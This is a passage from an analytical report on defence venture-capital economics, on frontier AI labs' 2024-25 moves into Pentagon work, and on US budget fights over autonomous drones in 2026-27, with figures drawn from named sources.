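Private investors moved faster than the government. US venture investment in defence start-ups doubled from $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022, according to figures collected by the political theorist Elke Schwarz in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025). Schwarz also quotes Hicks, who counted about $100 billion in deals between 2021 and early 2024. Investment in 2022 and 2023 can't account for all of that, so a lot of the money must have arrived in 2021, before the invasion. The war sped up a boom that had already started, but investment did not rise steadily afterwards. Project Ploughshares' *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation* cites a McKinsey figure of $31 billion for 2024, up by a third in a year, which implies that 2023 was well below 2022. Definitions of a "defence" start-up vary widely, so all these totals should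 be treated as rough, as should the larger ones for 2025 and 2026.

As recently as 2020, the investor Katherine Boyle told Defense News (2020) that "the math is the reason" most funds stayed away. She said this was partly because large arms makers bought smaller firms for their contracts and did not pay the high prices that venture investors needed.

A venture fund collects money from pension funds, insurers, foundations and rich individuals, and buys shares in young companies. The fund's managers typically charge 2 to 3 percent a year and keep 20 to 30 percent of the profit. They have to turn the shares into cash within about 10 to 12 years, by selling the companies to bigger ones or listing them on the stock market. Most funds aim to return three to five times what they invested.

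Here is what that means for a fund with invented round numbers:

| Step | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investors put in money | | $1 billion |
| The fund promises them three times as much | $1 billion × 3 | $3 billion to return |
| It owns 10 percent of its companies when it sells | $3 billion ÷ 0.10 | Companies worth $30 billion in all |
| Buyers pay five times yearly revenue | $30 billion ÷ 5 | $6 billion in sales every year |

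The whole of Replicator's yearly budget would cover a twelfth of those sales.

A few companies have to produce nearly all of the fund's returns. Slides from the Military Health System Research Symposium give a rule of thumb for ten investments: six fail completely, three roughly return the money, and one has to pay for everything. If the $1 billion fund puts $50 million into each of 20 companies, 12 become worthless and six return $300 million in total. The last two together must bring in $2.7 billion, or 27 times what the fund paid for them. Each would have to be worth $13.5 billion and sell $2.7 billion a year. Nobody knows at the start which two will succeed, so the fund has to push all 20 to grow that much.

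The sales a company must reach to justify an investment depend heavily on how much buyers will pay for each dollar of revenue. A Hoover Institution guide for founders assumes they will pay ten times revenue, and calculates that a $300 million fund with a 10 percent stake needs to believe a company can reach annual sales of about $300 million. At the same multiple, the $6 billion in the table falls to $3 billion. Investors have usually paid more per dollar of revenue for software companies than for arms makers, which helps explain why firms that build aircraft and submarines often talk about their software.

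The same arithmetic favours products that sell in large volumes. However good a specialised machine is, selling 40 of them to an army is no use to the fund unless each one is extremely expensive. At $50,000 per drone, $6 billion a year is 120,000 drones. An army buying drones on that scale would run short of trained pilots, which gives the maker another reason to offer autonomy.

Delay reduces investors' returns. Tripling their money in ten years is a return of about 11.6 percent a year, but if the sale slips to year twelve, the return drops to 9.6 percent. The start-up faces pressure much sooner, because it usually has to raise more money every 12 to 18 months and show each time that it has become more valuable. A signed contract is its most convincing evidence, which may be why a contract with a $200 million ceiling is worth announcing even when little of that money has been committed.

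Foreign customers help a company because a single government can cancel an order or take too long. Once the company has developed a drone for one army, selling it to a second costs much less, provided the company's own government permits the export. The company therefore has an interest in selling to as many armies as it can, and their rules on selecting targets will differ.

Venture investors would be just as happy with a jammer or an underwater sensor as with a lethal autonomous weapon, if it sold in the same quantities. Their investments also may not pay off. Fortune reported in 2026 that several multibillion-dollar companies, including Shield AI, still had no programme of record. An investor writing for CNAS (2026) warned that returns depend on demand that can survive budget cuts and new administrations.

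### Who pays for a careful test

Large arms makers have often developed weapons under cost-plus contracts, in which the government repays the allowed costs and adds a fee. Start-ups such as Anduril pay for development themselves. The US Navy has similarly begun to require developers of medium-sized uncrewed ships to deliver a working vessel without research money up front, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*.

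If engineers working under a cost-plus contract want another $10 million and six months to measure how often a drone mistakes a tractor for a howitzer, the government pays as long as it agrees that the work is needed, so the contractor loses almost nothing by being thorough. At a start-up, the $10 million comes from investors, and with a 10 percent profit margin the test has to bring in $100 million of extra sales to pay for itself. The six months also delay the next round of funding.

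So contractors have more incentive to test carefully under a cost-plus contract, but only when the buyer asks for the tests. They also have an incentive to work slowly in general. GAO, the US Congress's spending watchdog, has complained for decades that the Pentagon measures success by money spent. It describes nearly 10,000 Army headsets going into storage because they don't meet soldiers' needs.

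Developing at its own expense gives a company a strong reason to look for failures that a customer will notice. A crash in front of a general can lose it an order, and Ukrainian units complain quickly. It has less reason to look for rare failures. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a target once in 5,000 flights will probably get through every demonstration. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 5,000, the company would need about 15,000 trials without a mistake. It has little commercial reason to run them unless the buyer demands the result or a court might make it pay damages for harming the tractor driver. Steckler suggests that companies have a longer-term reason to test, because soldiers will use these systems widely only if they trust them. He wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing and warns against gutting it. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field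 weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that some of the Pentagon's fast-track weapons programmes already fall outside the formal remit of its main testing office.

### Schwarz's argument and the investors' reply

Schwarz thinks that venture capital is changing how armed forces think, as well as what they buy. Venture firms offer their own investors growth in the value of companies, and weapons are a means to that growth. Defence used to be a poor place to find it, because contracts took years and an arms maker buying a start-up might pay only one or two times what investors had put in, while software investors hoped for ten times. In her account, venture firms therefore had to change the start-ups' customers, the armed forces.

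She describes several ways they tried. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture firm, spent $1 million on lobbying in 2023. More than 50 former Pentagon officials went to work for venture firms or similar investors. In June 2023, a group of 13 investors and companies, including Anduril and Palantir, wrote to the defense secretary asking for faster buying and more help for start-ups. SpaceX sued the Air Force over launch contracts in 2014, and Palantir sued the Army in 2016. Investors and founders also repeatedly claimed that war with China was close, that the old arms makers were useless and that software would decide who won.

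Schwarz's evidence that the Pentagon listened comes mainly from the language it uses. A 2022 guidebook told officials to "fail fast, fail cheap". Hicks said at an Andreessen Horowitz event in 2024 that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", though she added that this must not include breaking the law or violating the Constitution. Schwarz also points to contracts that skip the normal purchasing rules and carry less oversight, and to Replicator's deadline of two years at most, which suited investors. She fears that armies will end up with flawed products that kill civilians, and that an industry that needs to grow very fast will welcome war, or at least the expectation of it. In a shorter essay, *Unicorns for Uniforms*, she adds that the need to grow discourages start-ups from being prudent and encourages them to make promises they can't keep.

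The first half of this argument is convincing, because investors said openly what they wanted and the Pentagon gave them a fair amount of it. It is much harder to show that they caused the change in military culture. The Pentagon opened its Silicon Valley office in 2015 and ran Maven in 90-day sprints in 2017, before most of the venture money arrived, and it had its own reasons to hurry once it saw what drones were doing in Ukraine. Slogans in a guidebook are also weak evidence of how officers decide whom to attack. In January 2023, in the middle of the boom, the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 and kept its senior review for autonomous weapons. To support her fears about flawed products, Schwarz would need to compare the accidents and civilian deaths caused by start-ups' weapons with those caused by older firms' weapons, and she does not. She also uses the Brookings contract figures as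 a sign of military demand, but those figures show much more growth in contract ceilings than in commitments.

Investors reply that the old system was worse. If a start-up spends $200 million on a drone that doesn't work, its shareholders bear the loss instead of taxpayers. If the drone works, the government can see the finished product and its price before buying. *The New Arsenal*, an account by the investor Alumni Ventures, says the new firms reinvest, while older ones concentrate on recovering costs. New entrants also threaten the five big American contractors, which had faced little outside competition for decades. In its pitch to investors, Anduril promised to save taxpayers "hundreds of billions of dollars a year" while making tens of billions itself.

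That last promise is hard to believe. Even $200 billion would be almost a quarter of the US defence budget, and more than the $148 billion the Pentagon requested for all research, development and testing in 2025. The general point about risk is more convincing, and GAO's complaints support it. But private investors don't bear all the risk. The Pentagon now has an office that can offer loans and guarantees to defence start-ups, and the Hoover Institution has proposed giving small firms larger public awards, which private investors would match.

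The claim about monopolies depends on what happens after a start-up establishes itself. Competition from Anduril or Palantir can push prices down while they are still trying to enter the market. But a fund that needs one company to return 27 times its investment is hoping that company will become a dominant supplier. In 2024 two Palantir employees and the head of another technology firm argued that the military should relax its demands to own the intellectual property in what it buys. If it did, switching suppliers could become very expensive for a government that had built its drone fleet around one company's software.

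## 2024 and 2025: Frontier AI labs lift their bans on military work

At the start of 2024, defence start-ups were selling weapons openly, but several companies with the most capable AI models still had written rules against much military work. Over the next 13 months, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google all loosened their rules, some by deleting a ban and others by making exceptions. By July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI held Pentagon agreements worth up to $800 million in total.

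### OpenAI removes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the policy to ban using its service "to harm yourself or others". The new version kept "develop or use weapons" as an example but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the change, which became widely known through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

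Niko Felix, a spokesperson for OpenAI, first explained that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember. Felix wouldn't say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that the new policy would provide "the ability to have these discussions". Days later, OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, Anna Makanju, said at the World Economic Forum that the work with the Pentagon had begun, according to NBC San Diego.

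It is unclear how much the old ban prevented. In 2023, OpenAI refused to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software, was already a large defence contractor. Some military staff also seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork.

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety. A lot of weapons work is legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected the narrower wording to let OpenAI support the systems around a weapon as long as it didn't work on the weapon itself. She called that distinction disingenuous, because a weapon depends on the command systems that direct it.

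Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, saw OpenAI's policy change as a way into a lucrative market, where the company could help analysts interpret data or write code. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reported that by October 2024 OpenAI was approaching military customers more actively and had hired a security executive from Palantir.

### Meta, Anthropic and the Anduril partnership

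Meta released its Llama models for free, but its terms of use banned their use for military purposes, warfare and espionage. On 4 November 2024, Meta said that US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir, could use Llama for such work. It made similar exceptions for a few close American allies and kept the ban for everyone else.

Meta could hardly enforce that ban, since anyone could download the models and run them privately. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Meta called this use unauthorised. The ban had therefore mostly restrained customers who respect licences, such as American contractors, which gave Meta a decent argument for exempting them. Llama was free, so licence fees can't explain the decision. Meta said it wanted American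 open models to succeed over Chinese ones. It probably also hoped for goodwill in Washington, though that is an inference.

Anthropic started making exceptions a few months before Meta. In June 2024 it said that selected government agencies could use its Claude models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. It still barred them from using Claude to design or use weapons, run disinformation campaigns, censor people or carry out malicious hacking. In November, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that Claude would run inside Palantir's software on networks cleared for secret information.

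This put Claude near the early steps of the kill chain. An analyst could ask it to summarise everything known about an enemy unit, and an officer could later use the summary to choose a target. Whether that counts as "use of weapons" depends on how many of the steps before a strike the term covers, and Anthropic's published exception didn't specify this.

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership to improve defences against drones. OpenAI's models would help Anduril's systems detect and assess aerial threats and respond faster. OpenAI presented the work as protecting people from attack and therefore within its rules. But a gun that shoots down a drone is still a weapon, so OpenAI must have been reading its ban on weapons as a ban on harming people. Suchman's prediction came true in less than a year. The project was among the easiest military projects to justify, since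 its targets were uncrewed aircraft.

### Google drops its pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the AI Principles it had published after the Maven protest, removing all four exclusions, including the one on weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead its development.

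In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It also requires that likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks. The other companies had narrowed their bans or made exceptions, but Google dropped its list of forbidden applications entirely. It could now approve a weapon if it judged the benefits large enough.

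### Four agreements, $200 million each

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, matching the one it gave OpenAI in June. The office wanted help with "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). An agentic system carries out actions as well as producing text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) compares an AI that recommends a hotel with one that books the room on your credit card.

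The office left the mission areas vague. The notices for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refer to "warfighting and enterprise domains", which could mean anything from payroll to planning an operation. They don't mention weapons that select targets. Breaking Defense notes that the military had already tried AI agents for staff work, while severely restricting any project that would let software use lethal force without human authorisation.

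Anthropic said it would build prototypes trained on Pentagon data and help officials anticipate how adversaries might use AI. OpenAI said the Pentagon would have to follow OpenAI's usage policies under the contract, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

The deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are prototype "other transaction" agreements. Congress created these agreements so that the Pentagon could buy experimental technology without most of its normal purchasing rules, and the two sides can negotiate terms that a standard contract would set in advance. If a prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can move to a production contract without holding a new competition, so a small agreement can be worth much more than the money in it.

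These agreements are also hard for outsiders to follow. They are exempt from disclosure on the government's main public spending site, according to Jack Poulson, who tracks military technology contracts in a newsletter. One of them, for Microsoft's augmented-reality goggles, a project Poulson calls "ill-fated", had a ceiling of $22 billion.

The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to Anthropic at signing, according to HigherGov's record of the award, and the same sum to Google, according to a copy of the official notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). OpenAI had received the same amount. HigherGov lists the $1,999,998 as the entire potential value of Anthropic's award and describes it as fully funded, so the Pentagon would have to amend the agreement before Anthropic could earn any of the other $198 million. In October 2025, OpenAI signed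 a one-year agreement with US Cyber Command for training on an AI platform. It was worth $3.5 million, all obligated at the start, according to HigherGov's record. That was more than the Pentagon had obligated at signing under OpenAI's $200 million agreement.

Here is how the full ceiling compares with each company's revenue at about that time. Anthropic reported its own figure, Google's covers all of its parent company, Alphabet, and xAI's is a forecast that Bloomberg reported in June 2025.

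| Firm | Revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $350 billion in 2024 | 0.06 percent |
| OpenAI | $10 billion run-rate, June 2025 | 2 percent |
| Anthropic | $5 billion run-rate, August 2025 | 4 percent |
| xAI | $500 million expected for 2025 | 40 percent |

The shares would halve if the Pentagon spread the money over two years, which is how long Anthropic says its agreement lasts. The Pentagon had committed only $2 million, an amount that OpenAI, with annualized revenue of $10 billion, took in roughly every two hours.

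The full ceiling would have been a large addition to sales only for xAI. But Bloomberg also reported that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month, enough to use up $200 million in six days. Investors mattered far more to all these companies than the Pentagon did. OpenAI, for example, had raised $40 billion in March 2025, fifty times the combined ceiling of the four agreements.

### Why sign for so little money?

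The companies most often say they are motivated by a belief in defending democracies. Anthropic wrote that democracies must keep their technological lead to "protect against authoritarian misuse", Google's executives made a similar argument, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time of the Anduril deal that his company supported American-led efforts to make AI uphold democratic values. These statements may be sincere, but a company can make them without giving anything up. Anthropic later cut off customers linked to China at what it says was a large loss, which is stronger evidence that it holds this belief. But that policy also suited Anthropic because it was asking Washington for tighter controls on chip sales to China.

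Intelligence agencies can't use a model on secret material until it runs on their classified networks, so access to those networks was valuable to AI companies. Palantir already had software on them, so the partnership saved Anthropic a lot of time, and by July 2025 Anthropic was advertising its presence there as a reason to buy Claude. OpenAI kept mainly to unclassified work until February 2026. By then, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, it had changed its agreement with Microsoft so that it could sell to national security customers through rival cloud providers. The companies' efforts to get onto classified networks are documented, but it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that they signed the $200 million agreements for this reason.

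The labs' prices for civilian agencies are the clearest sign that they cared more about market position than immediate revenue. On 6 August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per federal agency, according to the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), the government's central purchasing agency. Six days later, GSA announced that Anthropic was offering Claude for $1 and extending the offer to Congress and the courts. In September, xAI offered its model for 42 cents, in a deal that GSA said had the lowest price and longest term so far.

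No company would make these offers for the money, and how quickly they followed one another suggests that each company was afraid of leaving the government to its competitors. Meanwhile, the agencies would get used to the products. As the first offers began to expire in 2026, GSA arranged discounted access to ChatGPT, with agencies paying by usage.

The same logic probably applied at the Pentagon. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a $2 million prototype raised a company's chance of winning a production contract worth $500 million a year by one percentage point. That would add $5 million a year in expected sales, more than the value of the prototype. The Pentagon's demand for AI turned out to be real. More than 1.3 million Pentagon staff used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the five months after it launched, according to DW. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims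 Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that by early 2026 OpenAI was also on a team competing in a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms, where its models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. Anthropic got no such benefit from its agreement, which collapsed in February 2026.

The labs may also have wanted government help with energy and chips, though this motive is more speculative. In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the White House that they needed government support to build data centres and power supplies. Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Neither company offered military work in return, so this is evidence only that both wanted help from the same government that was buying their models.

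Political favour is also hard to demonstrate. Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI* points out that xAI won its award while Musk and President Trump were publicly feuding, and days after xAI's chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages. The award is therefore unlikely to have simply rewarded an ally, though companies may still have signed partly to stay on good terms with Washington.

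The report carried by LexisNexis suggests that suppliers also benefit because large corporate customers see demanding government work as a sign of reliability. The labs haven't said this influenced them, but executives at other AI companies have said it influenced their own decisions.

### What AI executives told a military lawyer

Those executives spoke to Andrew Bowne, a US military lawyer, for his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. It went online in October 2025, but Bowne had finished it in February 2023, before the labs changed their policies. It therefore shows what decision-makers at AI companies had in mind beforehand, but not how the industry reacted to the changes.

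Bowne found 370 American companies whose AI products might have a military use. Managers at 111 of them completed his survey, and 58 of those managers volunteered for an interview. He planned to interview eight, added seven more, and stopped when he was hearing the same themes again. Of the 15 he interviewed, seven were chief executives and four held other top executive posts. Their companies ranged from firms with fewer than ten employees to some of the largest technology firms in the world. Three of the companies had no Pentagon contracts, and one sold only to the Pentagon. Bowne asked each person how the company decided which business to pursue and let the conversation develop from there.

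All 15 interviewees found the Pentagon attractive as a customer, and revenue was the only reason they all mentioned. Many also valued a Pentagon contract for its effect on other customers. An interviewee at a large software company called the Pentagon's approval "a credential towards security and trust" and said the company would prefer a Pentagon contract to an equally large one from a global retailer. The head of a start-up would accept a very low profit margin on defence work because the reputation it brought could earn ten times as much from commercial sales. The interviewees also liked the difficult problems, the chance to contribute to national security, and military staff who seemed to care about more than their bonuses. Most trusted the Pentagon, unlike some companies, not to steal their intellectual property.

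Patriotism was a more common reason in the survey than in the interviews. Of the 107 people who answered a question about why they worked with the Pentagon, 70 percent chose patriotism and 57 percent chose profitability. The patriotism figure may be somewhat inflated because respondents knew that a Pentagon employee was asking.

The buying process was the main thing that put companies off. One interviewee had submitted a proposal about two years earlier and was still waiting for a decision. Another compared the experience to "building pyramids in Egypt, one block at a time". At large companies, the promised technology could be obsolete before the contract began. Intellectual property came up more than any other subject. A standard contract can give the government broad rights over software developed with public money, and several interviewees would refuse any deal on those terms. They much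 preferred "other transaction" agreements, the type the Pentagon later used for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

No interviewee called ethical concerns about military AI an absolute bar to working with the Pentagon, but several at start-ups would not have been comfortable supplying technology for lethal use, even with a person in control. An interviewee at a large company was happy to provide the military equivalent of cars but would probably not build tanks. That company would sell general computer-vision tools, and if the Pentagon then put them on a drone, the interviewee said, "that's up to you". Most of the others accepted that their products might help to kill people. Several treated the matter as a commercial risk and worried that civilian customers would leave.

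In the survey, about 65 percent of respondents agreed that their company was comfortable with lethal uses of its product, 11 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. When 104 respondents chose from a list of reasons for avoiding the Pentagon, 68 percent picked the lengthy process and only 8 percent picked ethical concerns.

As Bowne says, there are good reasons not to generalise from this to the whole industry. The participants were volunteers from companies with products the military might want, and about three-quarters of the companies surveyed had already worked for it. People who found military work repugnant had little reason to answer. Bowne also chose interviewees who could help him develop a theory about contract law, so they were likely to talk about it. Even in a random sample of 15 companies, finding no absolute objection would be compatible with up to about 18 percent of such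 companies having one.

The interviews also cover people who decide what a company sells, and engineers may feel differently, as the surveys after Maven suggested. One of the survey's written comments describes several employees who refused to work on defence projects and objected to their company accepting such projects. Another describes a start-up that had won a small Pentagon research award. Twelve job candidates dropped out when they heard about the award, traditional venture investors became harder to persuade, and the company shut down in December 2019.

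## 2025 and 2026: Budgets, contracts and investment for autonomous weapons

In June 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In April 2026 it asked for about $74 billion for drones and defences against them in fiscal year 2027. Replicator, by comparison, had cost about $500 million a year. If the government spends on the new scale, defence start-ups will have the large-scale buyer their investors have been betting on. But most of the $74 billion was to come from outside the normal budget, and by November 2026 that part had little chance of passing Congress in full.

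### What Congress approved for 2026

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that aircraft made up $9.4 billion, or about 70 percent, of the 2026 request. The Pentagon also requested $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. Another $1.2 billion was for software that lets these machines work together "as a central brain", according to a senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. These parts add up to about $13.2 billion, which is less than the total request, so the official either rounded the figures or left something out.

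The budget covered remotely operated aircraft as well as autonomous ones, and some of the most expensive items carry fuel or cameras, so it was not a budget for lethal autonomous weapons. No published budget line separates out the machines that could select their own targets.

It is also hard to find out how much of the $13.4 billion Congress approved, because Congress doesn't vote on autonomy as a single item. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money by searching budget documents for words such as "autonomous". Only 62 of the 348 lines were for procurement. The closest thing to an answer is the Congressional Research Service's tally of individual aircraft. Here are its figures for five uncrewed types, in billions of dollars:

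| Aircraft | Regular request | Extra expected from reconciliation | Enacted in the regular budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| MQ-25 Stingray | 1.04 | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| Triton and Global Hawk | 0.70 | none | 0.69 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| MQ-1C Gray Eagle | 0.02 | none | 0.26 |
| Total | 2.29 | 0.79 | 2.50 |

In July 2025, Congress passed a law that gave the Pentagon $152.3 billion. It used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Pentagon has until September 2029 to commit the money, according to the Department of War's *FY2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan*.

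The Collaborative Combat Aircraft is a new uncrewed jet meant to fly beside crewed fighters. The Pentagon expected about four-fifths of the program's funding to come from the reconciliation law. That law often named a purpose without tying it to a budget line, so the Pentagon had broad discretion over where the money went. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the 2026 budget seemed to depend on reconciliation items "that simply are not in that bill".

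The Gray Eagle, an older, remotely piloted drone that the Army had decided to stop buying, got about 13 times what the Pentagon had asked for. For 2027 the House Appropriations Committee has again proposed more Gray Eagles than the Pentagon requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Support in Congress can therefore keep an established product selling after its main user has lost interest, a protection that a start-up with no programme of record lacks.

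### The $74 billion request

The 2027 request has two parts. One is $20.6 billion for a mixture of existing programmes, including the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the MQ-25 and drones that crash into their targets, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The other is $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance, which the Pentagon wanted Congress to fund through a new reconciliation bill. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it as follows:

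| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems for air, sea and land | $16.9 billion | 31 percent |
| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion | 27 percent |
| Logistics, such as leased sites and containers | $13.5 billion | 25 percent |
| Software for machines working together | $4.5 billion | 8 percent |
| Training, staff and exercises | $4.3 billion | 8 percent |

Less than a third of the money would buy drones, boats and vehicles. A quarter would be spent on storing and moving them, including on "thousands of modular container platforms", so companies that have never written targeting software could also benefit.

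The software funding is the most relevant to who selects targets. Part of it is for "intent-based tasking", in which a commander gives a goal and the software works out which machine should do what. Photographing a bridge wouldn't involve lethal autonomous weapons, but if the goal is to destroy the air defences in a valley, the software might choose the individual launchers, and the Pentagon's directive would then count the system as autonomous. The unclassified budget documents don't specify whether the software would choose targets in this way, and more detail is classified.

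The $14.4 billion for defences could also pay for autonomous weapons, though less controversial ones. It would protect more than 250 sites, partly with large numbers of interceptors. Interceptors that fire by themselves under a person's supervision can often skip the special senior review, like the ship's guns that shoot down missiles. Counter-drone weapons are therefore an attractive way for a company to start making autonomous weapons, because customers want them urgently, the approval process is lighter, and few engineers will resign over weapons that target machines.

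Press reports focused on the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which succeeded Replicator. DefenseScoop calculated in *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) that the group's budget was to grow by more than 24,000 percent, to as much as $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government said in *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) that this might be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The $54.6 billion is $1 billion more than the Drone Dominance request, probably because the group also asked for a little money from the regular budget.

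The 24,000 percent figure is accurate but misleading, because it compares a small office's budget with a programme that the Pentagon describes as a "multi-year investment" and that the Army, Navy and Air Force would largely carry out. A fairer comparison is with the $16.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems and counter-drone work in 2026. The $74 billion is about four and a half times as large. If the Pentagon spent the $53.6 billion portion over four years, that would be $13.4 billion a year, which happens to equal its 2026 request for autonomous systems.

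The same section of the request includes $46 billion for AI computing, nearly as much as for Drone Dominance. The Pentagon wants to replace scattered clusters of AI chips with large shared facilities, many of them government-owned, and with portable computing for units in the field. The computing money matters more to a frontier lab than any order for drones, because running its models on military networks requires computing power there. Another $500 million would fund projects that use AI for intelligence reports, cyber operations, manufacturing and maintenance.

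The Pentagon also wanted to lend much more. It asked for $20 billion to support loans by its Office of Strategic Capital, which could already lend up to $200 billion, and $1 billion for a fund that would invest in companies and technologies. These programmes cover minerals, missile parts and many other things as well as drones, but any loans to drone makers would shift more of the companies' risk to taxpayers.

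### Congress prefers a smaller, regular budget

In April, the Pentagon's budget chief, Jules Hurst, defended the use of reconciliation. He said the Pentagon had chosen items that needed a one-time increase, and wanted more flexibility over when to commit the money. Senior members of Congress disliked the idea from the start. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said regular appropriations were "the right way" to meet the military's needs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. His Democratic counterpart, Chris Coons, thought the whole request was far too large. By June, Senate appropriators openly doubted that another reconciliation bill would pass (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*).

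Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon could give up some "exquisite weapons", meaning very advanced and expensive ones, to pay for cheap autonomous ones. He asked how many the Pentagon was "willing to sacrifice" (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

In October Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation to mass-produce drones (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Five weeks later Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" and that any smaller bill would have to deal with the hole that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T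 Pentagon spending bill*). His view matters because the armed services committees would write the defence part of such a bill.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems in the Senate's spending bill, published that same week. That includes an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and an additional $2 billion for the military's counter-drone task force. The group's $3 billion is about 6 percent of the Drone Dominance request, but 13 times the group's entire 2026 budget. Some drone programmes probably sit elsewhere in the bill, so the $6.2 billion is probably not the full amount offered in place of the $74 billion. The bill had not become law by late November.

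Congress would also keep funding traditional weapons. The same bill would add $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35 fighters, more than it would add for the autonomous warfare group. It would also put $40.6 billion into new multiyear contracts for nine established munitions, such as Patriot interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. These come mainly from the prime contractors, who would get the promise of several years of orders that start-ups want. The bill has $1.9 billion for "new entrant munitions", including low-cost cruise missiles.

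The Senate Appropriations Committee writes in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that lasting progress needs steady increases and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". Start-ups also have an interest in steady money, at least in principle. A company can build a factory if it has orders every year, but a single burst of purchases might leave its machines idle by the third year. Still, a drone maker would probably prefer one-time spending of $53.6 billion to $3 billion a year, because the yearly spending would take nearly 18 years to reach the same total.

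### The offices that would do the buying

Hurst called the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group "a pathfinder" that tries out companies' systems, tests software for controlling them and gives the makers immediate feedback. The military services then run many of the programmes, and the group doesn't run most of the purchasing. Space Force Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said the group uses research money because drones change within weeks and the Pentagon doesn't want to keep buying one fixed design forever.

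This is sensible for an army but awkward for a venture investor. A start-up gets paid sooner, without waiting for a programme of record. But research money can buy equipment only in fairly small lots, as Whitney said, and the Pentagon may switch from one company's drone to a rival's within six months. Makers that can redesign quickly and still produce in quantity will do best.

*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. It would have "service-like authorities", presumably including some power to buy its own equipment, as the Army and Navy do. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wanted to move decisions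 and money closer to front-line units and put soldiers in direct contact with engineers. He concluded from Ukraine that adapting quickly matters more than any one type of drone.

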